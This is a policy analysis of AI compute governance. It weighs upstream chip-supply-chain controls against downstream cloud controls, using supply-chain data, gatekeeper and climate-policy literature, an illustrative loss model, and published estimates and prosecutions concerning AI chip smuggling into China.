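# Where to Place Controls on AI Compute: Upstream Robustness Against Downstream Context

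## The layers of the AI compute supply chain

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence. Most of it comes from specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. Developers need compute to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using a very large body of data, and to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. The most capable models need so much compute that governments have begun to treat it as a means of controlling AI. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Policymakers and researchers have also proposed licences for large training runs, checks on the customers of cloud companies, and an international agreement under which states would monitor one another's chips.

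A rule on chipmaking machines binds a handful of companies upstream, before anyone installs the chip. A rule on rented computing binds many more companies downstream, after the sale. A common argument is that upstream rules are hard to evade but cannot take account of how a chip is used, while downstream rules can take account of use but are easier to evade. Whether that is right depends a good deal on which firm does what, how many others could do it, and how much each firm learns about a chip's context (who uses it, where, to run what, and for what purpose). This section uses the Nvidia H100 as its example, a data-centre chip that has since become a unit for measuring computing capacity.

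### From the lithography machine to the finished chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on a silicon wafer in many layers, using a lithography machine to project each layer's pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands makes all the world's EUV machines (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, and that some analysts think a fab could make high-end chips without it, though with a significant loss of efficiency. ASML knows which fabs buy its machines but has little reason to know which chips they make, since the same machine can pattern a phone processor or an AI chip.

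TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, makes the H100's processor. It makes nearly all cutting-edge AI chips, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by the Taipei Times (2026). China makes some AI chips of its own, and Samsung also runs advanced fabs. TSMC has the full design of each chip it makes and knows who ordered it and how many wafers they want. It can usually tell an AI chip from a phone chip, but it has no dealings with the company that will eventually install the chip.

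The H100 has stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Koopmanschap and Barten list three producers: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. A memory maker knows little more than how many stacks each customer buys, which gives a rough check on how many AI chips are in production.

Packaging joins processor and memory on a common base. TSMC dominates this step too with its CoWoS process, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work). Packaging plants in Taiwan handle nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how many AI chips exist and who holds them, was able to track the chips through customs records, as 何 (2026) reported in the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.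 The packager is also the first firm in the chain to handle a complete AI chip that an inspector could count.

These producers have little spare capacity. The think tank IFP notes that TSMC and the main memory makers all describe their 2026 capacity as severely oversubscribed, with some customers offering twice the regular price. A buyer turned away by one supplier cannot easily order from another, and new capacity takes years to build.

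### Measuring a chip

The next layer is chip design. Comparing designers requires a common unit because their chips differ greatly in speed. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, which is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, measured in FLOP per second.

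An H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in 8-bit format, the specification that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses. Ten thousand of them would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at that speed, though real runs fall short of the peak.

The number format matters because a chip works faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, corrects for this by multiplying speed by the number of bits in each number. With speed in trillions of operations per second, the H100 comes out at:

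TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

In 16-bit format the chip performs about half as many operations as in 8-bit format, but on numbers twice as long, so the product of speed and bit width is about the same. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, notes that peak speed usually varies with bit width in this way, so a seller usually gains nothing by quoting a different format.

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is convenient, but it uses chips' specifications rather than their measured performance. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by that factor while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. Newer chips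 are evidently better at some work than their 8-bit speed suggests.

### Chip designers

Nvidia designed the H100, ordered it from TSMC and sold it. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, 65.5% of the total across the five largest designers, according to figures compiled in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Epoch AI also tracks a sixth designer, Cambricon of China. Meta and Microsoft design chips too, but produce far fewer than Google or Amazon, according to Epoch AI.

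Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share at over 90% in 2024, but only of data-centre GPUs, which excludes the custom chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. With those chips included, Nvidia has a large lead but not a monopoly. The lead also looks fairly stable, because sales of Google's chips have grown at about the same pace as the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, about double the figure nine months earlier. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found the same growth rate in sales across the whole industry.

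A chip designer knows its direct customers and what they ordered. It probably also knows the planned site for a large cloud company's order, because such orders involve hundreds of thousands of chips. When smaller buyers purchase through an intermediary, the designer may know only the intermediary.

### Server makers, distributors and owners

Server makers typically combine eight H100s with ordinary processors, networking and cooling in one server, and distributors resell the servers to buyers too small to deal with the chip designer. Nvidia and its rivals book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that this customer can be a server assembler instead of the company that will deploy the chips. There is no count of assemblers and distributors comparable to the figures for the layers above, but there are probably dozens of assemblers and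 many more resellers. Each knows the next buyer and a delivery address, and the machine may change hands again after that.

The data on who ends up owning the chips are far better. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on Epoch AI, give a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a named corporate owner. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten call these chips, but the figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, so they almost certainly measure computing power rather than the number of physical chips. Chips without a known owner make it particularly difficult to verify an international agreement.

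Epoch AI estimates that the five US "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data-centre fleets, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Ownership of compute is therefore quite concentrated downstream as well, although many smaller firms own the remainder.

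That remains the latest breakdown by owner, and it is quickly going out of date. If sales have grown since the last quarter of 2025 at the rate You found, about 2.5 times a year, designers sold roughly as much compute in the first nine months of 2026 as in all the years before. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gave newer figures, but by country. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. 何 gives a US share of 78% for the first half of 2026, and puts China's share of the world's AI chips by number at about 18%, higher than its share of compute because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker models. In the ownership data, Chinese companies held just over 5% of compute at the end of 2025. That figure and Epoch AI's 10% differ in method and period, and the ownership data leave out smuggled chips and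 foreign compute that Chinese companies rent, so neither corrects the other.

An owner knows where its chips are and how much power they draw. If it runs its own work on them, it also knows what they are used for. However, Epoch AI points out that a data-centre developer or outside investors may own part of the compute it attributes to a technology company, often through a joint venture. Locating the buildings is a separate task. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an Epoch AI count of more than 60 very large AI sites as of July 2026, with about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed compute. The count includes sites still under construction, so the percentage is hard to interpret.

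### Cloud companies, developers and end users

Companies often use AI chips that other companies own. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies, and smaller ones known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, specialise in renting out AI chips. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins surveyed the six largest public clouds, three American and three Chinese, in October 2023. They found 187 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions offered AI-capable GPUs. They could not learn how many GPUs each region had, because the companies treat the number as highly confidential and none of the ten experts they interviewed would or could supply it.

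A cloud company has each customer's account and payment method, and a record of how much compute they use and when. But it may not deal directly with the end user. Microsoft, for example, rents compute from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. The neocloud's customer is then Microsoft, not whoever is running the model.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates, with wide ranges, how much compute each of five leading model developers was using in December 2025. The median estimates, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Together that is about 6.1 million, or some 30% of the world's total. The rest is used for other purposes, including recommending content, placing advertisements, improving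 search and supplying thousands of smaller cloud customers. A regulator monitoring every chip would therefore mostly see chips that are not used to train frontier models.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has relied mostly on Amazon and Google. A company can also occupy several layers or change roles. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents them out, trains models and sells the results to the public, so rules for five layers could all apply to it. SpaceX, which built data centres for its own models, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

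A developer knows what it is training and why. It also receives the requests that end users send to its models, which in OpenAI's case come from around a billion users. An end user's purpose is often clear from the request, but only the user knows it for certain, since the same question about a virus can come from a student or from someone planning harm.

### Four properties that make compute governable

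Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why a government can regulate compute more easily than data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of AI.

Compute is detectable. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and storage. Such installations need large buildings, power connections and permits, and most are visible in satellite images. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

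Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can deny others access by disconnecting it, and a chip busy with one customer's work is not available to another. By contrast, anyone who has a copy of data or an algorithm can make more. Sastry and colleagues cite as an example the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method that had become public knowledge.

Compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good measure of a researcher's talent. Compute also comes from a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and no other input high on more than one.

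All four concern the chips themselves. They make it possible to find, count and withhold chips and to know who makes them, but they do not directly show what the chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that locating a data centre does not identify the models inside it, and that learning more would require the owners to monitor their customers and report on them, which raises privacy concerns. The last column of the table below lists what each firm would learn in the ordinary course of business, though a law could oblige it to find out more.

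| Layer | Firms that matter | Context available |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | One (ASML) | Which fab has the machine |
| Fabrication | One dominant (TSMC) | The chip's design, its designer and the volume |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | Who orders memory, and how much |
| Packaging | One dominant (TSMC) | Number of finished AI chips, by designer |
| Chip design | Six tracked by Epoch AI; Nvidia has about two-thirds of shipments | Direct buyers; for large orders, probably the site |
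| Server assembly and distribution | Probably dozens of assemblers and more resellers; no reliable count | The next buyer and a delivery address |
| Data-centre ownership | Five hyperscalers with 71% of compute, and a long tail | Location, power use, and the tenant or own workload |
| Cloud rental | Three large US clouds, several Chinese ones, many neoclouds | Customer account, payment, amount and timing of use |
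| Model development | About five at the frontier, many smaller | The training run and its purpose; users' requests |
| End use | Around a billion people for OpenAI alone | The user's own purpose |

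## The argument for a trade-off between robustness and context

The common argument about compute controls concludes that a government must choose between robustness, meaning that a control is hard to evade, and context, which lets a control treat harmful and harmless uses differently. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Upstream layers, such as lithography, fabrication and chip design, have few firms and poor substitutes.
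2. A control on those firms is therefore hard to evade.
3. Upstream firms cannot see who uses the chips or what the chips run.
4. Downstream operators, such as cloud companies, can see both.
5. Downstream layers have many firms, so a customer whom one firm turns away goes to another.

It follows that moving a control downstream gains context and loses robustness, and moving it upstream does the reverse.

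### Which premises the conclusion needs

The trade-off exists only if premises 2 to 5 are all true. If chip makers could see how customers use their chips, an upstream control would be better on both robustness and context. If barred customers had nowhere else to go, a downstream control would be better on both. If cloud companies knew no more than chip makers, a downstream control would be easier to evade and would not draw on any more context, so there would be no reason to choose it. Premise 1 matters only as evidence for premise 2, and it is not sufficient evidence.

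The gap arises because a scarcity of suppliers prevents bypass but not every kind of leakage. A buyer whom Nvidia turns away will struggle to find an equivalent chip from another designer in the same quantity, but it may still get an Nvidia chip from somebody who bought one legally. Premise 1 could therefore be entirely true even if smuggling were extensive. The inference from having few suppliers to having little evasion looks safest for lithography machines, because ASML knows which fabs buy them. It is less safe for finished chips, which can change hands several times.

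Premise 5 also combines two problems, supervision and evasion. Having many cloud companies makes supervision expensive, but a barred customer cannot evade the ban by switching companies if the law binds them all. Evasion is possible even in a concentrated market if a few suppliers are outside the law's reach. A customer barred by all five US hyperscalers could turn to smaller owners of compute, some of them abroad. The risk of evasion therefore depends on how much compute the unbound firms could offer, not on how many firms there are.

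Only part of the argument matters for some goals. A government that wants to deny a particular buyer all advanced compute does not need to know what that buyer would run, so it can ignore premises 3 and 4 and ask only which placement lets less compute through.

Two further assumptions usually go unstated. One is that the government will choose a single layer. The other is that the regulated firm must also be the one that sees how the compute is used, and must act at its own point in the chain.

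### The compute-governance papers of 2024

The argument draws much of its material from research published in 2024. Sastry and colleagues used their four properties of compute to argue for the chip as a point of control. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued for using companies that provide compute to others as a point of control. These companies stand between the government and AI developers, and can check customers' identities, keep records and cut off access.

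A chip seller can distinguish between buyers, and a cloud company can also distinguish, at least roughly, between workloads. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers already hold enough billing and basic technical data to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the work has used. They also say that providers cannot currently verify details such as the type of training data, or whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Premise 4 is therefore true only in a limited sense, because a cloud company could probably tell that a customer is training a very large model without learning what the model is for.

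Neither paper treats the two kinds of control as rivals. Heim and colleagues want duties on cloud companies to complement the regulation of developers. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry alongside required reports from cloud companies and limits built into hardware. They also list diversion, evasion, circumvention and decoupling (a country building its own supply chain) among the risks of governing compute, so they did not regard upstream control as completely reliable. Heim and colleagues similarly say that their cloud scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. That problem would remain even if the world had only ten cloud companies, because it comes from differences between jurisdictions.

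### Gatekeepers

Lawyers faced a version of this problem decades before anyone proposed regulating AI chips. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who could have prevented a wrong they did not commit. His term "gatekeeper liability" covers private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, as an accountant does by declining to approve a fraudulent company's accounts.

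*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applies Kraakman's four conditions for such a duty to the internet. There must be serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter, and private incentives for gatekeeping must be missing or inadequate. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". Finally, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

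The last two conditions correspond closely to robustness and context. If the trade-off argument is right, no firm in the compute supply chain meets both, because the chip maker can refuse reliably but cannot detect misuse, and the cloud company can detect some misuse but cannot stop the customer from going elsewhere. Kraakman wanted the same gatekeeper to meet both, so on his view a strong market position would not be enough to justify a duty on a chip maker that could not tell good customers from bad ones. He also considered the harm to innocent third parties, who here are the permitted users a control blocks.

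Kraakman distinguished several roles a gatekeeper can play. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail some simple test, a chaperone monitors and influences a client over a long relationship, and a whistleblower alerts the authorities. A chip exporter that checks buyers against a list acts as a bouncer. A cloud company could play any of the three roles, depending on what the law requires.

Zittrain's history also suggests that what a firm can see is partly the firm's own choice. In 1991 a US court treated CompuServe, an early online service, as a distributor of an allegedly defamatory newsletter because the court believed CompuServe could not screen what its users uploaded. Zittrain says this belief was wrong. In 1995 another court held a competitor, Prodigy, to the stricter standard of a publisher because it did screen messages. The court recognised that Prodigy might respond by becoming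 more passive. Congress later overrode that decision by statute, but the same incentive can arise elsewhere. If the law punishes cloud companies for what they know about their customers, some will arrange to know less, and premise 4 will become less true.

Gatekeepers can also lose their position. Zittrain describes how newer file-sharing software removed the central services that courts could hold responsible, so a legal defeat for the company Grokster had no practical effect on the use of such software. A customer who buys chips instead of renting them similarly removes the cloud company as a gatekeeper.

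According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), a gatekeeper rule is justified only if combining it with direct liability deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives would. For compute, the obvious alternative is to penalise the developer or user who breaks the rule. Such penalties are of little use against a foreign government or an anonymous criminal, but more useful against a large company that has assets and can be located.

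### Lessons from climate policy

Economists have studied the same choice of layer for regulating greenhouse gases. Mansur (2012), in *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy*, calls it vertical targeting. His main example is petrol. The United States had about 150 refineries, 390 major wholesale terminals, 105,000 petrol stations and 244 million registered vehicles. The vehicles emit nearly all the carbon dioxide, but refineries are far easier to regulate.

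Mansur's approach is to add up four costs for each layer v and choose the layer with the lowest total:

Total cost(v) = AddCost(v) + l(v)·κ + AddDmg(v) + OffLoss(v)

AddCost is the cost of failing to reward good options. A rule on the sulphur content of coal, for example, would give power plants no reason to install scrubbers that remove sulphur from their exhaust. The second term is the number of regulated firms, l, multiplied by the cost of monitoring each one, κ. AddDmg is the damage from leakage, which depends on how much unregulated suppliers expand when the regulated price rises. OffLoss is the expected net loss from offsets, which are credits for firms that reduce pollution in ways the main rule does not measure.

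Each term has a counterpart in compute. AddCost becomes the value of harmless work that a broad chip control prevents. Monitoring costs are small for a few chip makers and large for thousands of cloud companies. The closest thing to an offset is a licence for a buyer who promises acceptable use. Mansur's objection to offsets also applies to such licences. Firms know their intentions better than the regulator does, so the wrong firms may apply.

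Mansur's treatment of leakage is the most useful part for the trade-off argument. He concludes that, other things equal, a government should regulate the layer where unregulated foreign supply responds least to higher prices. This separates the two problems in premise 5, since the number of firms appears in the monitoring term and the response of unregulated suppliers appears in the leakage term. He also describes "reshuffling", in which total production stays the same but sellers direct the clean product to regulated buyers and the dirty product to everyone else. Similarly, regulated cloud companies might report almost no prohibited work because that work had moved to unregulated ones, while total prohibited use was unchanged.

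Williams (2012), in *Comment on "Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy"*, explains that many economists favour upstream rules for carbon because emissions were directly proportional to fuel use. Capturing carbon at the exhaust was not economically viable, so a regulator who knew the quantity of fuel also knew the emissions and had nothing to gain from monitoring the user. With compute, the same chip can do the same number of operations for a hospital or a weapons programme, so a regulator cannot tell the two apart from the count of operations. The climate case for upstream regulation therefore does not transfer directly to compute, although its points about monitoring costs and leakage do.

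Williams adds that legislators often exempt favoured groups, such as owners of older cars, and that such exemptions are much harder to write into a rule on refineries. It is unclear whether this advantage carries over to chips, where a single decision can loosen controls on a whole category of products.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

The most direct challenge to the trade-off comes from political science. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) study economic networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub may use it to cut adversaries off from the network (the "chokepoint effect") and to collect information that passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect").

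Both effects come from the same position, so a hub can in principle offer robustness and context together. In Farrell and Newman's example, the United States and its allies could obtain information from the hub of the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers, and could also exclude states from it, as long as they agreed with one another. On the internet, the United States could obtain information but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut out. The difference came from law and institutions as well as the shape of the network.

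This suggests that premise 3 is true of chips but not of hubs in general. A payment message names the payer and the recipient, so a financial hub learns about the use by carrying the message. TSMC is also a hub, but chips leave its factories before anyone has used them, so the information about their use does not exist yet. A large cloud company is closer to the financial case because the work runs on its machines.

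Farrell and Newman exclude markets for commodities that have a significant number of suppliers and don't need network infrastructure. If rented compute became such a commodity, they would expect neither effect. If economies of scale instead kept most of it with a few large companies, a government with jurisdiction over those companies might have a good deal of both. Premise 5 therefore depends partly on how the cloud market develops, and the market's present concentration among hyperscalers is some evidence against the premise.

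A chokepoint also works only while a government is willing to use it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which sought to restrict access to US chips, as the fullest expression of the chokepoint argument. President Trump scrapped the rule in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, while Congress pushed for tighter ones. The control weakened because policy changed, not because the supply chain became less concentrated, and no premise about suppliers can rule out such a change.

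### Who is bound, who observes and where the control acts

"Placement" can refer to which firm the law binds, who observes the use, or where in the chain the control takes effect. The trade-off argument does not distinguish between these meanings. They often coincide, as when a law requires a cloud company to check its customers and close the accounts of those who fail.

Requiring chip makers to ship chips that report their location is a harder case. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, takes this approach. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the bill would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export. These mechanisms may include periodic checks of a chip's location through contact with a server. The bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence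 of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

This is an upstream control in the sense that it binds a firm upstream, where there are few firms, but its information comes from downstream. The observation happens after installation, and whoever runs the server receives it. The control may take effect upstream or downstream, because a report alone stops nothing, and someone must then refuse further sales, investigate the owner or disable the chip.

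The case also shows that context includes several kinds of information. A location report could reveal that a chip is in the wrong country, but not who is renting it remotely or what it is running. Premise 3 would therefore become false for location but remain true for users and workloads. The duty also would not apply to chips from makers not subject to the law, so bypass would be as easy or as hard as before.

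Contracts can separate the roles too. When the United States loosened restrictions on a class of chips just below the frontier, it attached conditions to the export licences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that licensees must identify and document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access by third parties. The exporter has the duty, but most of the facts are in the buyer's data centre. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article on firms as public enforcers, describes a wider pattern in which regulators require firms to reserve a contractual right to inspect third parties and to punish violations. Such a right gives an upstream firm access to context that it would otherwise lack. It also relies on a seller to scrutinise its own customer, and the Institute for Security and Technology says that the policy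 change raised immediate questions about enforceability.

| Control | Who is bound | Who observes | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling chips to a listed buyer | Chip designer or exporter | The same firm, at the sale | The sale |
| Chips that report their location | Chip designer or exporter | Whoever receives the reports | The installed chip, or later sales |
| Export licence with conditions on use | The licensee | Mainly the buyer, with records for the licensee | The sale and the data centre |
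| Identity checks on cloud customers | Cloud company | Cloud company | The customer's account |

The trade-off is therefore strongest where one firm must do all three jobs. Where the law can bind a chip maker and obtain information from a data centre, the question becomes how reliable that information is and who will act on it.

### A simple model of the choice

The model below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It compares two placements of a single control by the harm each lets through and the benefit each destroys:

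Loss = p·e·H + (1 − p)·r·B

Here p is the share of compute use that the government wants to prohibit, and e is the fraction of that prohibited use that escapes the control. H is the harm from each unit of prohibited use. The control also wrongly blocks a fraction r of permitted use, and each blocked unit would have produced a benefit B.

Let e_u and r_u be the values for an upstream control, and e_d and r_d those for a downstream control. The upstream control has the smaller loss when:

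p·H·(e_d − e_u) > (1 − p)·B·(r_u − r_d)

The left side is the extra harm the upstream control prevents, and the right side is the extra benefit it destroys. Premises 2 and 5 imply that e_d is larger than e_u. Premises 3 and 4 imply that r_u is larger than r_d, because a less informed control blocks more harmless work.

Suppose 10% of prohibited use escapes upstream control and 50% escapes downstream control, while the upstream control blocks 30% of permitted use and the downstream control blocks 2%. If a unit of prohibited use does ten times as much harm as a unit of permitted use does good (H = 10B), the condition becomes 4p > 0.28(1 − p), so upstream placement is better when p is above 6.5%. If harm and benefit are equal (H = B), it is better only when p is above 41%.

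The next table gives the loss per unit of compute, as a multiple of B, when H = 10B. The last column shows the loss when both controls are used, assuming they fail independently, so 5% of prohibited use escapes and 31.4% of permitted use is lost.

| Prohibited share p | No control | Upstream only | Downstream only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.100 | 0.307 | 0.070 | 0.316 |
| 5% | 0.500 | 0.335 | 0.269 | 0.323 |
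| 10% | 1.000 | 0.370 | 0.518 | 0.333 |

When only 1% of use is prohibited, the upstream control is worse than no control, because it blocks far more harmless work than harmful work. At 10% it is clearly better than the downstream control, and using both is better still. The figures for using both are probably optimistic, because someone who obtains chips illegally and runs them privately avoids both the chip control and the cloud control. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on securities law, argues more generally that the deterrent effects of several gatekeepers can depend on one another and that dividing the work among them can leave gaps.

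The value of p depends heavily on which compute is being considered. Most governments would presumably want to prohibit only a small share of the world's AI computing, but they may want to prohibit nearly all of the computing done by one sanctioned military laboratory. The same values of e and r can therefore favour different placements for different purposes.

The model omits Mansur's monitoring costs, which would count against downstream control, and the loss of privacy when cloud companies monitor their customers. It assumes that harm is proportional to compute, but a dangerous training run may need a large amount in one place. In that case, a 10% leak spread over many small buyers could do much less than 10% of the harm. The model also treats e and r as fixed for each layer, although a government can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other.

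The most serious omission is that suppliers adapt. A control on chips raises the return on making chips that it does not cover, so e_u should rise over time. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises current debate for relying on static estimates of capacity that do not model how restrictions change investment and substitution. It reports that domestic chips were expected to supply 30 to 40% of China's AI compute by 2026, up from under 10% in 2024. These figures suggest that e_u is rising, although they do not measure it and China would have developed chips to some extent anyway.

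If e_u rose from 10% to 40% in the example with H = 10B, upstream placement would be the better choice only if the prohibited share were above 22%, instead of 6.5%. If e_u reached 50%, the same as the downstream value, upstream placement would never be the better choice. Downstream suppliers adapt too, probably sooner, since a new cloud company can buy its chips while a new chip maker has to learn to produce them. An upstream control might therefore have its largest advantage in the first years and lose it gradually as the substitutes improve.

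## How well upstream controls resist evasion

Premise 1 of the trade-off argument, that upstream layers have few firms and poor substitutes, fits the supply chain well. Premise 2, that controls on those firms are therefore hard to evade, is weaker because buyers can resell finished chips. If resale is the weak point, controls should be hardest to evade where the first customer keeps the product and easiest where it is resold several times. The published evidence mostly fits that pattern, although foundries (companies that make chips to other firms' designs) have a separate problem with customers who misdescribe their orders.

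### Estimates of chip smuggling into China

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Smuggling looked minor at first. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, and plausibly a few thousand, would enter China in 2023.

Two years later, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a far higher estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from many simulations of two assumed smuggling routes, one with small orders and one with large, using inputs from known cases where possible. The report presents the result as a distribution of possible outcomes, not a count of confirmed smuggling. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute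 that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40%.

CNAS had other reasons to think the number of smuggled chips was large. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it calls this data patchy and likely unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate through 2025, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The table shows its comparison with earlier work, also in H100-equivalents, including an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology.

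| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The figures agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took some of its assumptions about Chinese dealers from CNAS.

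Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that number to account for false or overstated claims, then raised it to account for undetected cases, reaching a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the volume each handles and added an allowance for chips that buyers bring in without a dealer, reaching a median of about 700,000.

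A rough export-side estimate of total diversion depends heavily on the detection rate. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. Counting three-quarters of the first and half of the second leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents across all cases. Subtracting another fifth, Epoch AI's median allowance for inaccurate reports, leaves about 153,000. If journalists and investigators have found 25% of all diversion, the true total is about 610,000. It is about 190,000 if they have found 80%, and about 1.5 million if they have found 10%.

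Nobody has measured that detection rate. Epoch AI based its median of about 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Chinese-side estimate helps somewhat because it doesn't use a detection rate, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks. Smuggling in the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents seems likely, but the evidence doesn't justify a more precise figure.

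These totals include only hardware that entered China physically, and leave out compute that Chinese customers rent abroad.

### Charges and convictions

Courts have established much less than this. According to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*, the US Commerce and Justice Departments said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. The allegations involve billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors.

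The largest case involves servers made by the Californian company Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the company with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The company is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three. The second defendant, Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive (The Vanguard USA, *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*).

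Sun's plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only about $510 million of servers there, from a few weeks in April and May 2025. At the average price Epoch AI uses for the whole case, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 141,000 for the full $2.5 billion. Other passages suggest that prosecutors believe most of the servers went to China.

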